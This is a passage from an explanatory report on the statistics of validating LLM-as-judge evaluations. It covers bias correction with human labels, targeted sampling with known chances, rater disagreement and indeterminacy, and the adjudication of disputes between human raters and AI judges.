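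The correction works even if the judge is biased, as long as the items for human grading are chosen at random and the human labels are good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a chatbot's plain-writing mode makes answers shorter and the judge prefers longer ones. A person grades 15 randomly drawn answers from each version of the chatbot without knowing which version they came from, and the correction uses those grades to estimate the judge's error. If the human labels are wrong, the correction moves the estimate towards the wrong answer.

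### How many labels the correction can save

Without the correction, a model's score can be far off even when the judge usually agrees with human raters. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that is right 90% of the time could overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten. Without further assumptions, it could reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 20 points.

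A weak judge can rank strong models in reverse order. Suppose each question in a task has two possible answers, and the judge's own answers, 84% of which are correct, serve as the key. Two models both answer that 84% of the questions correctly. The first also gets another 4% right, and the second another 10%. The judge marks these additional correct answers wrong, so it scores the first model at 96% and the second at 90%, although their true accuracies are 88% and 94%.

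The correction fixes the bias, but Dorner and colleagues proved that it can't save many human labels in the situations where developers most want help. They measured the saving as the factor by which the judge multiplies the value of each human label:

saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the report's first table, where the human and the judge agreed on 84% of 1,000 items, ρ is 0.53 (the same as kappa, because both raters passed the same share of items). The factor is 1.4, so 100 human labels would give at most the precision of 140.

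Their main result is that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the factor can't exceed 2. For example, a model might be right on 90% of tasks, and the judge's verdicts on it might be right 90% of the time. With the judge's help, 100 human labels would then give as precise an estimate as 125 labels without it if wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common, or as 180 if all of the judge's mistakes are wrong fails.

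Intuitively, a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many can't help much in finding them. Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often well below 2.

The limit assumes that every item has the same chance of human review. It also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a program can verify. More generally, if the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the factor could be as high as 8, so a good judge of a mediocre model can save a lot of human work. The same limit applies to any imperfect substitute, including crowdworkers used in place of experts.

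*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses a similar formula to plan how many human ratings a study needs. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and ρ² is 0.7, which is higher than Dorner and colleagues' limit for frontier models. With 2,000 AI ratings, the study needs 65 human ones. It needs at least 60 however many AI ratings it adds. The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimated it would leave the main study with too few human ratings.

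### Targeting with known chances

Random samples work badly when the outcome of interest is rare. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI model placed only 10.3% of people's written answers in the category of interest, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 such answers. To get more, the researchers selected part of their sample by the AI's label. Because this can inflate agreement with the AI, they also reported agreement on the 100 answers they drew at random. Each rater marked only 9 to 13 of those as positive, too few to measure agreement precisely.

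Supporters of targeting have a more general solution. A developer can give likely disputes a higher chance of selection, record the chance for every item, and weight each human label by one divided by that chance. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection then stands for ten items. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with the judge's labels:

estimate = average over all items of [judge's label + (human label − judge's label) × S / π]

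S is 1 if a person labels the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's chance of selection. If every item has the same chance, this is essentially the formula from *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

Suppose that an AI judge passes 800 of 1,000 outputs. The developer has some way of predicting disputes, such as disagreement among several AI judges, and it flags 200 items. People label half of the flagged items and a tenth of the rest:

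| | Flagged items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of selection | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Items labelled | 100 | 80 |
| Weight of each label | 2 | 10 |
| Only the judge passes | 30 | 4 |
| Only the human passes | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated disputes in the pool | 80 | 40 |

The raw sample contains 44 disputes in 180 items (24%), but the weighted estimate for the pool is 120 in 1,000 (12%). Weighting also changes the correction to the judge's pass rate from −13 points to (−20 × 2 − 4 × 10) / 1,000, or −8 points, which puts the human pass rate at 72%.

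The targeted sample gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. A simple random sample of 180 items would have given about 2.3, and matching the targeted sample would have taken about 210 random labels. Targeting therefore helps only modestly here. Its weakness is that four labels supply half of the correction, as the right-hand column shows.

The developer in this example made flagged items five times as likely to be selected as the others, which is too high. Zrnic and Candès show that an item's optimal chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error, which for pass-or-fail labels is the square root of the dispute rate. Disputes are eight times as common among the flagged items (40% against 5%), so those items should be only √8, or about 2.8, times as likely to be selected.

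*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also finds modest benefits. In one example, the AI ratings predict human ratings well for half of the items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly for the other half (0.3). The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling the same share of each half would require about 101. Across the designs the paper compares, the saving over an equal share ranges from about 2% to 12.9%.

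Zrnic and Candès report much larger savings, in one case more than 80% of the labels. That figure compares their method with using human labels alone, so it includes savings from good machine predictions as well as from targeting.

Targeting can do worse than random sampling if it relies on poor predictions of where the judge errs. If an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection is sampled and turns out to be disputed, it counts as 1,000 disputes. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing in some uniform sampling, so that no item's chance of selection is close to zero. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can still produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, and proposes a safer version of the method. This matters for AI judges because their stated confidence can be worthless, as it was in Lail's experiment with dice.

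*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, similarly recommends using the AI labeller to help choose which comments people should label, but taking the published result and its margin of error from the human labels.

### When the chance is zero

Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, because their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. Suppose the developer in the example had labelled only flagged items. From those labels, the developer would estimate 80 disputes among the 200 flagged items. The other 800 could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 disputes, so the dispute rate for the pool could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Labelling all 200 flagged items would not narrow the range for the other 800.

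A developer who assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the other 800 items is often assuming what the check is meant to establish. A small random sample of those items would provide evidence instead. If people labelled 300 of them and found no disputes, the developer could be about 95% confident that the dispute rate among the 800 was below 1%.

This situation occurs in practice. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three AI models labelled 20,000 items by whether a company's accounts complied with a reporting rule. The researchers put all 8,839 items on which the models disagreed forward for human annotation and excluded the 11,161 on which they were unanimous. They wanted the human labels for testing ways to combine conflicting AI labels, and the design suits that purpose. The labels can't show how often the unanimous models were wrong, though. (In Kohli's panel of nine judges,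 the unanimous label was wrong 9% of the time.)

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows how to target a sample without creating this gap. Three AI models read descriptions of public spending and voted on whether each was research. The researchers divided the texts into six groups by the pattern of votes, including groups where all three models agreed, and drew a sample from every group for humans to rate. Within a group, texts with larger sums of money had a higher chance of selection, and the researchers recorded each chance. However, 391 texts could not be selected because the amount used to set their chance was not positive. Their exclusion has little effect on an estimate of total spending, but no weighting could correct for it in a count of research projects.

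### Three ways of drawing the human sample

Social scientists face the same choices when AI models label their data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 AI models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the full set of human labels supported. With AI labels alone, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest.

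They then added limited numbers of human labels, drawn in three ways:

- Random sampling gave every text the same chance.
- Low-confidence sampling took the texts on which the AI model stated the lowest confidence.
- Active sampling used a second model to predict where the AI label was wrong, and made the chance of selection proportional to the predicted error, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in.

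For each kind of sample, they tried using the human labels alone, adding the AI labels without a correction, and adding them with one. The low-confidence method gives texts above the cut-off no chance of being selected, so a correction based on weights has no sound basis, however many texts people label. Active sampling avoids this problem because it draws part of its sample uniformly, which gives every text some chance of being selected.

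Baumann and colleagues stress that the way researchers use human labels affects their error rates. With just 100 human labels and no AI labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Adding thousands of AI labels without a correction raised it to between 30% and 40%. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This fits the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, since a correction can remove the bias and still leave an estimate too imprecise to detect a real difference. Even 1,000 human labels used alone left an overall risk of error of about 20%.

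These figures are for fairly clear cases. Before testing, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. The error rates could well be different in a pool that included disputed texts.

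## The case for keeping disagreement instead of resolving it

A random sample can correct an AI judge's pass rate only if the human labels are right. For many factual questions, we can reasonably assume they are. But two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive, or about what "helpful" means when the instructions don't define it. A person and an AI judge may disagree in the same way without either making a mistake.

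Active learning treats this disagreement as uncertainty that more labels cannot reduce, so it collects labels for other items. Supporters of keeping disagreement want developers to record it. They argue that a disputed item may show whose judgement the AI judge follows, and that a reviewer who declares one label correct discards that information.

Disagreement isn't worth keeping on every task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. If raters count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and their totals differ, someone has miscounted. When raters judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll want to preserve the resulting differences. Many tasks lie in between, such as saying what an unclear photograph shows. Even on subjective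 tasks, some disagreement comes from inattention or poor instructions.

### When a rater would accept either label

Most rating tasks make people pick one label even when they find several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for items with more than one reasonable label. It compares a forced choice, where the rater picks a single label, with a response set, where the rater ticks every label that seems reasonable.

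Suppose that people and two AI judges decide whether 1,000 replies are rude:

| Replies | Number | Labels people find reasonable | People choose | Judge A chooses | Judge B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly polite | 600 | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude | Not rude |
| Borderline | 200 | Either | Not rude | Rude | Not rude |
| Plainly rude | 200 | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude on 100, not rude on 100 |

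For every reply, judge A and the human raters accept the same labels as reasonable. When forced to choose one label, though, judge A calls the borderline replies rude, while people call them not rude. Judge A therefore matches people on 800 of the 1,000 replies, and judge B matches them on 900. A developer choosing by agreement would pick judge B, even though it misses half of the plainly rude replies. All 100 of judge B's disputes with people are mistakes, while all 200 of judge A's are false disputes, because each side would have accepted the other's label.

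Forced choices can't expose this problem, because the same votes fit many different opinions. If 30% of raters call a reply rude, the share who would accept that label could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues use β for the chance that a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. In this case:

share who accept "rude" = share who choose "rude" + β × share who choose "not rude"

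If β is 0, 30% of people would accept calling the reply rude. If β is 0.3, the share is 30% + 0.3 × 70%, or 51%. A filter that blocks replies when this share is at least 50% would block this one only in the second case.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 existing rating tasks, with nine commercial models as judges. They chose judges by the usual agreement figures and used those judges to filter outputs or to estimate how common a property was. The chosen judges performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the work, with eight models, they found that β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges rating the fluency of summaries. On that task, one standard measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and following that ranking added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On some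 other tasks, choosing by the usual figures led to the right judge.

The weak point is that the researchers simulated the response sets, using values of β measured in the AI judges, instead of collecting them from people. The experiments therefore show what would go wrong if people differed from AI judges in handling borderline items as much as the judges differ from one another, but whether people differ that much is an open question.

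The proposed remedies take so little effort that they are still worth trying. A developer can tell raters how to label borderline items, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe", or let them tick every reasonable label. If raters have already made forced choices, the developer can collect both forced-choice and tick-all answers on about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the simulations. For disputed items, the rater should tick the acceptable labels before seeing the AI judge's verdict.

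### Which people the judge agrees with

An AI judge can also agree with one group of people and not another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, an AI judge's scores for a set of summaries tracked the experts' scores but not the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference.

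The two groups seem to have measured different things. Each of 16 systems had summarised the same 100 articles. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on the article being summarised. Their consistency would not help a developer compare the systems, so the gap between the groups is hard to defend as a simple difference in taste. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

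In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a larger collection of 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated by two crowdworkers and two experts. On pairs where the experts' majority label differed from the crowd's, one AI judge agreed with the crowd on 46.3%, with the experts on 34.0% and with neither on 19.7%. Two other judges also agreed more often with the crowd (about 40%) than with the experts (about 33%).

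This lean towards the crowd is fairly weak evidence about whose standard the judges follow. Each group had two people, so a "majority" often depends on a tie-breaking rule, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. The judge with the strongest lean also reversed its preference on 44.6% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Over all the pairs it judged, including those reversals, it agreed with the crowd only 2.6 percentage points more often than with the experts.

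The difference between the human groups is better established. Jha found 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. The experts' labels and the crowd's labels still ranked the six models in the collection in the same order. In a ranking of ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places depending on which group's labels were used. The choice of raters also matters whenever someone uses the labels one by one, as in training or in a review of disputed items.

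Agreement also depends on what the raters are asked to judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between the judges and the people was 88% of the level among the people when they rated how well an answer did its task, but 58% and 66% of that level on two more subjective criteria. Reporting a single agreement figure for each judge would hide this difference.

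### Same observations, different winners

People and AI judges may notice the same things about two answers and still prefer different ones. This seems to explain many of the disagreements in *JudgeProfile*, where AI judges agreed far more often on single attributes than on the overall winner. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

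The researchers described each judge's priorities with a statistical model:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives it, and b allows for a general lean towards A or B. σ turns the total into the probability that the judge chooses A. Suppose A is more insightful (d = 1), B is more specific (d = −1) and b is 0. A judge with weights of 2 for insight and 1 for specificity gets a total of 1 and has a 73% probability of choosing A. If the weights are reversed, the probability is 27%. The two judges will therefore usually choose different winners, even though they agree on which answer is more insightful and which is more specific.

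Each judge's fitted weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 when the researchers split its data in half. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.575, even when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to the same attribute judgements. So the judges seem to have lasting differences in priorities.

A second test suggests that priorities don't explain all the disagreement. The researchers selected cases where there were at least 20 attributes that both judges had judged consistently, and the judges didn't conflict on any of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with about 26% across the whole collection. Some of the extra disagreement probably came from conflicts over attributes, including factual ones such as accuracy, although pairs without such conflicts may just be easier to judge.

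If a dispute does reflect different priorities, the developer can change the weights without changing the judge. Learning new weights from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. But someone still has to decide whose priorities the reference labels should represent.

### Telling opinions from slips

The main objection to keeping disagreement is that it can excuse mistakes. A rater who clicked the wrong button and a rater with an unusual opinion look the same in the data, so developers who keep both labels as "perspectives" also keep the error.

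Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many ratings express no opinion at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) They cite Philip Converse's 1964 research, in which people's answers to some political questions months apart were close to random. Other raters make up a preference on the spot, or hold a real preference but misunderstand the question. In two collections of ratings, dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping any group of raters would change some majorities, so this doesn't establish that the new verdicts are better, but it does show how much an apparent division of opinion can depend on people who contradict themselves.

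The most direct test is to have the same people rate the same items again. If a rater's label changes, it was probably a slip or a weak preference. For pass-or-fail labels, the two kinds of disagreement can be separated roughly:

share of items with a lasting difference = (d − w) / (1 − 2w)

Here d is how often two people disagree with each other, and w is how often a person disagrees with their own earlier label. If d is 26% and w is 10%, people have lasting differences on about 20% of items. If d were also 10%, slips alone could explain all the disagreement. (The formula assumes that slips are random and equally common everywhere, and that raters have forgotten their first answers.)

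Studies that asked people to rate the same items twice have found both stable disagreement between raters and inconsistency within them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who saw the same pair of responses again changed their scores by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but different raters' scores correlated at only 0.45 to 0.69. This suggests that each rater has a stable personal standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between two responses after three days. The choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better".

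Disagreement can also shrink when annotators score the same texts again. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores on a subset of 250 texts had correlations below 0.25. When two of them rescored the subset, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Some of the texts had first scores more than 50 points apart, so regression to the mean may account for part of the rise.

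This test is useful but very rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported how consistently each annotator labelled the same item at different times.

Repeat ratings can't show that a stable label is right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who are asked twice whether it is true that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of broken bones. One has medical knowledge and says "true" both times, while the other says "false" both times. Their disagreement is stable, but the claim is true and the second person is wrong.

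### Explanations and clearer questions

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, with names removed, and said whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

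In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper might charge "as low as 5 or 6 cents" for an insert, and annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes, apparently after misreading cents as dollars. Everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation given for this answer. Another annotator said the statement ruled out a price of $5 and later withdrew that label, although two colleagues found the explanation reasonable. The method counts both labels as errors, but only the first is clearly wrong.

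Annotators withdrew at least one label on 37.6% of the pairs, and agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variety remained. These pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement, and reading other people's explanations may have persuaded some annotators to give up a defensible label. Still, the result supports both sides of the argument, because the data contained both real mistakes and real differences.

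Some disputes call for better instructions. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people grading AI answers to riddles agreed well on whether an answer was right (κ 0.80) but much less on which of 13 types of error it contained (κ 0.41). The researchers mostly blame their guideline, which was unclear about when to give partial credit, for example. Recording those disputes as differences in values would be a mistake. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot, then checking whether each disagreement comes from the task design, the wording or the raters' personal judgement.

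They also warn against making the rules too rigid. Researchers studying television violence once defined their categories so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their raters agreed with one another on a result that few viewers would have accepted.

Asking raters about separate attributes is often better than imposing an artificial definition of a broad term. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may give the same ratings when retested. Asking about the three qualities separately would show that the raters had been answering different questions.

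### Acting on a divided verdict

A developer who keeps disagreement needs a judge that can represent it, for instance by predicting what share of people would call a post hateful. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat comparable models in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items that strongly divided people. A judge that is good at finding the majority label may therefore be poor at detecting that the majority is small, although the models tested are now old.

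The way of asking mattered even more. In 98% of comparisons on the divided items, asking a model directly how people would split worked better than running it ten times and counting its answers. The confidence scores that Jain and colleagues used for routing came from repeated runs, so a developer shouldn't assume they show how people would split.

Even a good estimate of how raters are divided doesn't settle what to do. Kraus and Kroll describe a company choosing between two filters that block controversial questions from reaching a chatbot. The filters disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions, and the stricter one alone flagged 988 of these. Eighty people resembling the chatbot's users then rated 50 of the 988, with about 16 ratings per question. They agreed only slightly (an alpha of 0.21), but on most questions they leaned towards saying that an answer would involve opinions or values. Kraus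 and Kroll concluded that the stricter filter was the better choice. But the raters had only judged whether an answer would involve opinions or values, and some may have wanted the chatbot to answer anyway.

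## Who turns out to be right in disputed items

When a human rater and an AI judge disagree about a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers resolve the disagreement through adjudication, a further review that decides which label is right, or that neither is. They can roughly predict the result from how accurate the rater and the judge each are.

### Why the better rater wins most disputes

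Suppose that every item is either a pass or a fail. The AI judge is right on a share a of the items, the human is right on a share h, and their mistakes are independent. In a dispute, either the AI is right and the human is wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or the human is right and the AI is wrong, which has probability h(1 − a). So:

chance that the AI is right in a dispute = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

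In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. With independent mistakes, 1,000 sentences would divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 707 | 99 |
| Human wrong | 170 | 24 |

The two would disagree on 269 sentences, or about 27%, and the AI would be right on 170 of those, or about 63%. The AI is right more often in these disputes because it makes fewer mistakes overall, 123 against the human's 194.

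The 99 disputes where the human was right contain four-fifths of the AI's mistakes. A developer who always sided with the AI would usually be right but would correct none of those mistakes.

The side that is right more often can also differ between groups of items. People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences, and the formula predicts that they would be right in 62% of the disputes there. Always siding with the AI would therefore be a bad rule for those sentences, where disputes should also be about twice as common as elsewhere.

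In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If d is the share of items in dispute, this version of the formula holds for any two-way choice:

chance that the AI is right in a dispute = ½ + (a − h) / 2d

When both raters tend to err on the same items, there are fewer disputes but the gap in accuracy stays the same, so the more accurate rater is right in a larger share of them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two AI judges and 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-6 Astra matched 93.1% of the supplied labels, while JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns only a label and its probabilities, matched 78.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been about 89 disputes, with GPT-6 right in 79% of them. There were 69, and GPT-6 matched the supplied label in 60 of them, or 87%.

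### What the reviewers found

Researchers have adjudicated disputes on several very different tasks:

- Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for wrong labels in four older data sets, which record whether a text is consistent with its source.
- Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied whether the passages cited in AI-written answers support the sentences that cite them. TREC is a long-running series of tests of search technology.
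- Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, had eight AI models decide which of ten themes appeared in extracts from interviews.
- Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent that decides how urgently a clinician should respond to a patient's blood pressure, oxygen or weight reading taken at home.
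- Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap AI models grade proofs.

Li and colleagues also had a reviewer check the labels supplied with three benchmarks.

| Study | Reviewer | What the reviewer could not see | Items reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Both labels | All disputes in four samples of 160 | AI right in about 46% |
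| Thakur and colleagues | One independent person | Apparently both labels | 537 random disputes | AI right in 51–52%, human in 31–37%, neither in the rest |
| Zhao and Liu | Three experts | Not stated | 266 disputes | AI right in 87.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Two physicians | Each other's grades | The 17 most severe cases where the agent was more alarmed | Agent's level or higher in 11, a level in between in six |
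| Grayzel | A stronger AI model | Both labels | 40 of 121 disputes | AI right in 18, human in 22 |
| Li and colleagues | One team member | Supplied labels and AI verdicts | 163 items that either AI judge got wrong by the supplied labels, plus 20 controls | In one benchmark, label wrong on 24 of 26 items that both judges contradicted |

These results can't be averaged into a general rate at which AI judges are right, because each depends on how good the particular people and models were. Even within Nahum and colleagues' study, the original label was wrong in about 28% of the disputes in one data set and 62% in another. Their AI labels came from four models that are now obsolete. How often the original label was wrong also depended heavily on the models' confidence, as the fact-checking figures would suggest. When their confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong in more than two-thirds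 of the disputes.

In the TREC study, the annotators and GPT-4o chose between full, partial and no support, so both could be wrong when they disagreed. When the reviewer chose one of the two disputed labels, it was GPT-4o's about 62% of the time. In a second set of topics, the annotators saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, so in every dispute an annotator had deliberately overruled it. Again excluding items where the reviewer chose a third label, the reviewer still agreed with GPT-4o in 58% of disputes.

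Some of GPT-4o's success may reflect a difference in strictness. When the annotators worked without its labels, GPT-4o gave the more lenient label in about 70% of the disputes. The reviewer was lenient too, choosing "full support" for half of the items, while the annotators chose "no support" for 47%. A lenient reviewer would tend to side with GPT-4o even if the annotators had read every passage carefully.

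Zhao and Liu report the clearest win for AI over human raters, but it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The 11.4% they give as the error rate for human coding is how often two research assistants chose different labels. If the assistants' mistakes were independent, each was right on about 94% of items. The majority vote of the AI models was right on 93.7%, so the formula predicts that humans and AI would be right about equally often on the disputed items. The assistants may have shared many mistakes, perhaps by misunderstanding a theme in the same way, or the experts may have favoured the AI.

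The number of disputes may also be inflated. The assistants labelled only 710 items (71 extracts, each checked for ten themes), and 266 disputes would be 37% of them. But Zhao and Liu say that 4.7% went to the experts, which matches 266 out of the 5,680 decisions made by the eight models. If they counted each model's disagreement separately, one wrong human label could have been counted as up to eight disputes.

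The disputes over mathematical proofs were much more evenly split. Grayzel's three models passed a proof only if each gave it at least six points out of seven. Of 1,000 proofs, the models alone passed 45 and the human graders alone passed 76. GPT-5.5 then graded 25 of the 45 and agreed with the models on ten. It also graded 15 of the 76 and agreed with the models on eight. Weighted by the size of the two groups, its rate of agreement with the models was about 48%, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

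Li and colleagues found that most of a judge's apparent errors can come from bad labels. HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, gives each question one answer labelled correct and one labelled false. On 240 of these answers, GPT-6 appeared to make 32 mistakes and JEV 30. After the reviewer corrected the labels, GPT-6 had four mistakes and JEV had ten. But on the 350 difficult pairs, the review slightly widened the gap between the two judges, from 14.6 points to 16.0. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong judge is right whenever it contradicts a label.

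### What a sound adjudication needs

Reviewers shouldn't know which label came from the AI. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer they knew was from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

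The physicians in the triage study faced a similar risk. They saw the agent's full reasoning and the original clinicians' grades, so they knew which side had raised the concern and why. Their approval may have been justified, but the study doesn't show how much it depended on the quality of the agent's decision and how much on the persuasiveness of its explanation.

If reviewers need explanations, they could see a case for each label without being told which one the AI chose. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which arguments for both answers improved people's accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The debate that Jain and colleagues showed their raters had no detectable effect, so showing both cases is a reasonable precaution but has not been proven to work.

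Reviewers should see agreed items mixed in with the disputed ones. If they see only disputes, they know that someone has made a mistake on every item, and nobody checks the labels that both sides accepted. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the AI models agreed with it, so every correction moved a label towards the models' combined verdict. The measured accuracy of GPT-4, one of those models, rose from 73% to 83%. Much of that gain may be real, but the procedure could not have lowered the combined verdict's score, even if the verdict shared many mistakes with the original labels.

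Li and colleagues included 20 controls, items that neither AI judge had got wrong according to the supplied labels. That is enough to make the reviewer less certain that each item contains a mistake, but too few to measure how often undisputed labels are wrong. Even if all 20 labels were right, the error rate among the other undisputed items could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Reviewers also need to be able to say they can't decide. Li and colleagues' reviewer did so on 11 of the 69 disputes between GPT-6 and JEV over the difficult pairs, and on 7 of the 29 from an easier benchmark. Forcing a choice would have turned some of these into arbitrary wins. An undecided item may lack the necessary evidence, or it may have no right answer, in which case the disagreement may be worth keeping.

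Reports should list undecided and intermediate results separately. Kim and colleagues say that the physicians' final decisions confirmed none of the 17 alarms as excessive. But in six of the 17 cases, the physicians chose a level between the agent's and the original clinicians', so they supported the agent's level or a higher one in only 11.

The reviewer should have no stake in either side. Nahum and colleagues adjudicated their own disputes, although they hid the labels, which reduced the scope for bias. The company that developed the triage agent funded its evaluation and employed the researchers.

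An AI reviewer may share the AI judge's biases. Thakur and colleagues gave their disputed items to Llama 3.1 as well as to the independent person. On items from the first set of topics, Llama agreed with GPT-4o more than the person did (a kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29), so using Llama as the adjudicator would have made GPT-4o look far better. AI reviewers don't always favour the AI judge. In Grayzel's study, GPT-5.5 slightly favoured the human graders. But a developer would need human reviews to check whether an AI reviewer is biased towards the judge.

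It is better to use more than one reviewer, because reviewers make mistakes too. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on only 76% of items before discussing their differences. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 86% of the time. If an AI judge were right in 90% of disputes, a reviewer with that accuracy who erred at random would find it right in about 79%, because random mistakes pull the result towards an even split.

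Finally, the review should cover all the disputes or a random sample of them. Kim and colleagues had 143 readings on which the agent differed from the majority of the original clinicians. They chose the 17 that the agent rated at least two levels more urgent, because they thought a mistake there would matter most. They didn't have anyone adjudicate the 38 readings that the agent rated less urgent than the clinicians did, including two with a gap of at least two levels, even though a missed emergency is usually worse in triage than a false alarm.

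Choosing the largest gaps also favours the agent through regression to the mean. The clinicians repeated their own grade only about 76% of the time, so some of the 17 cases probably had unusually low human grades by chance. A fresh grade would tend to be higher even if the reviewer had never seen the agent's verdict.

### Whether people's advantage shrinks

If human accuracy stays at 80.6% while the AI judge improves, the formula for independent mistakes gives these results:

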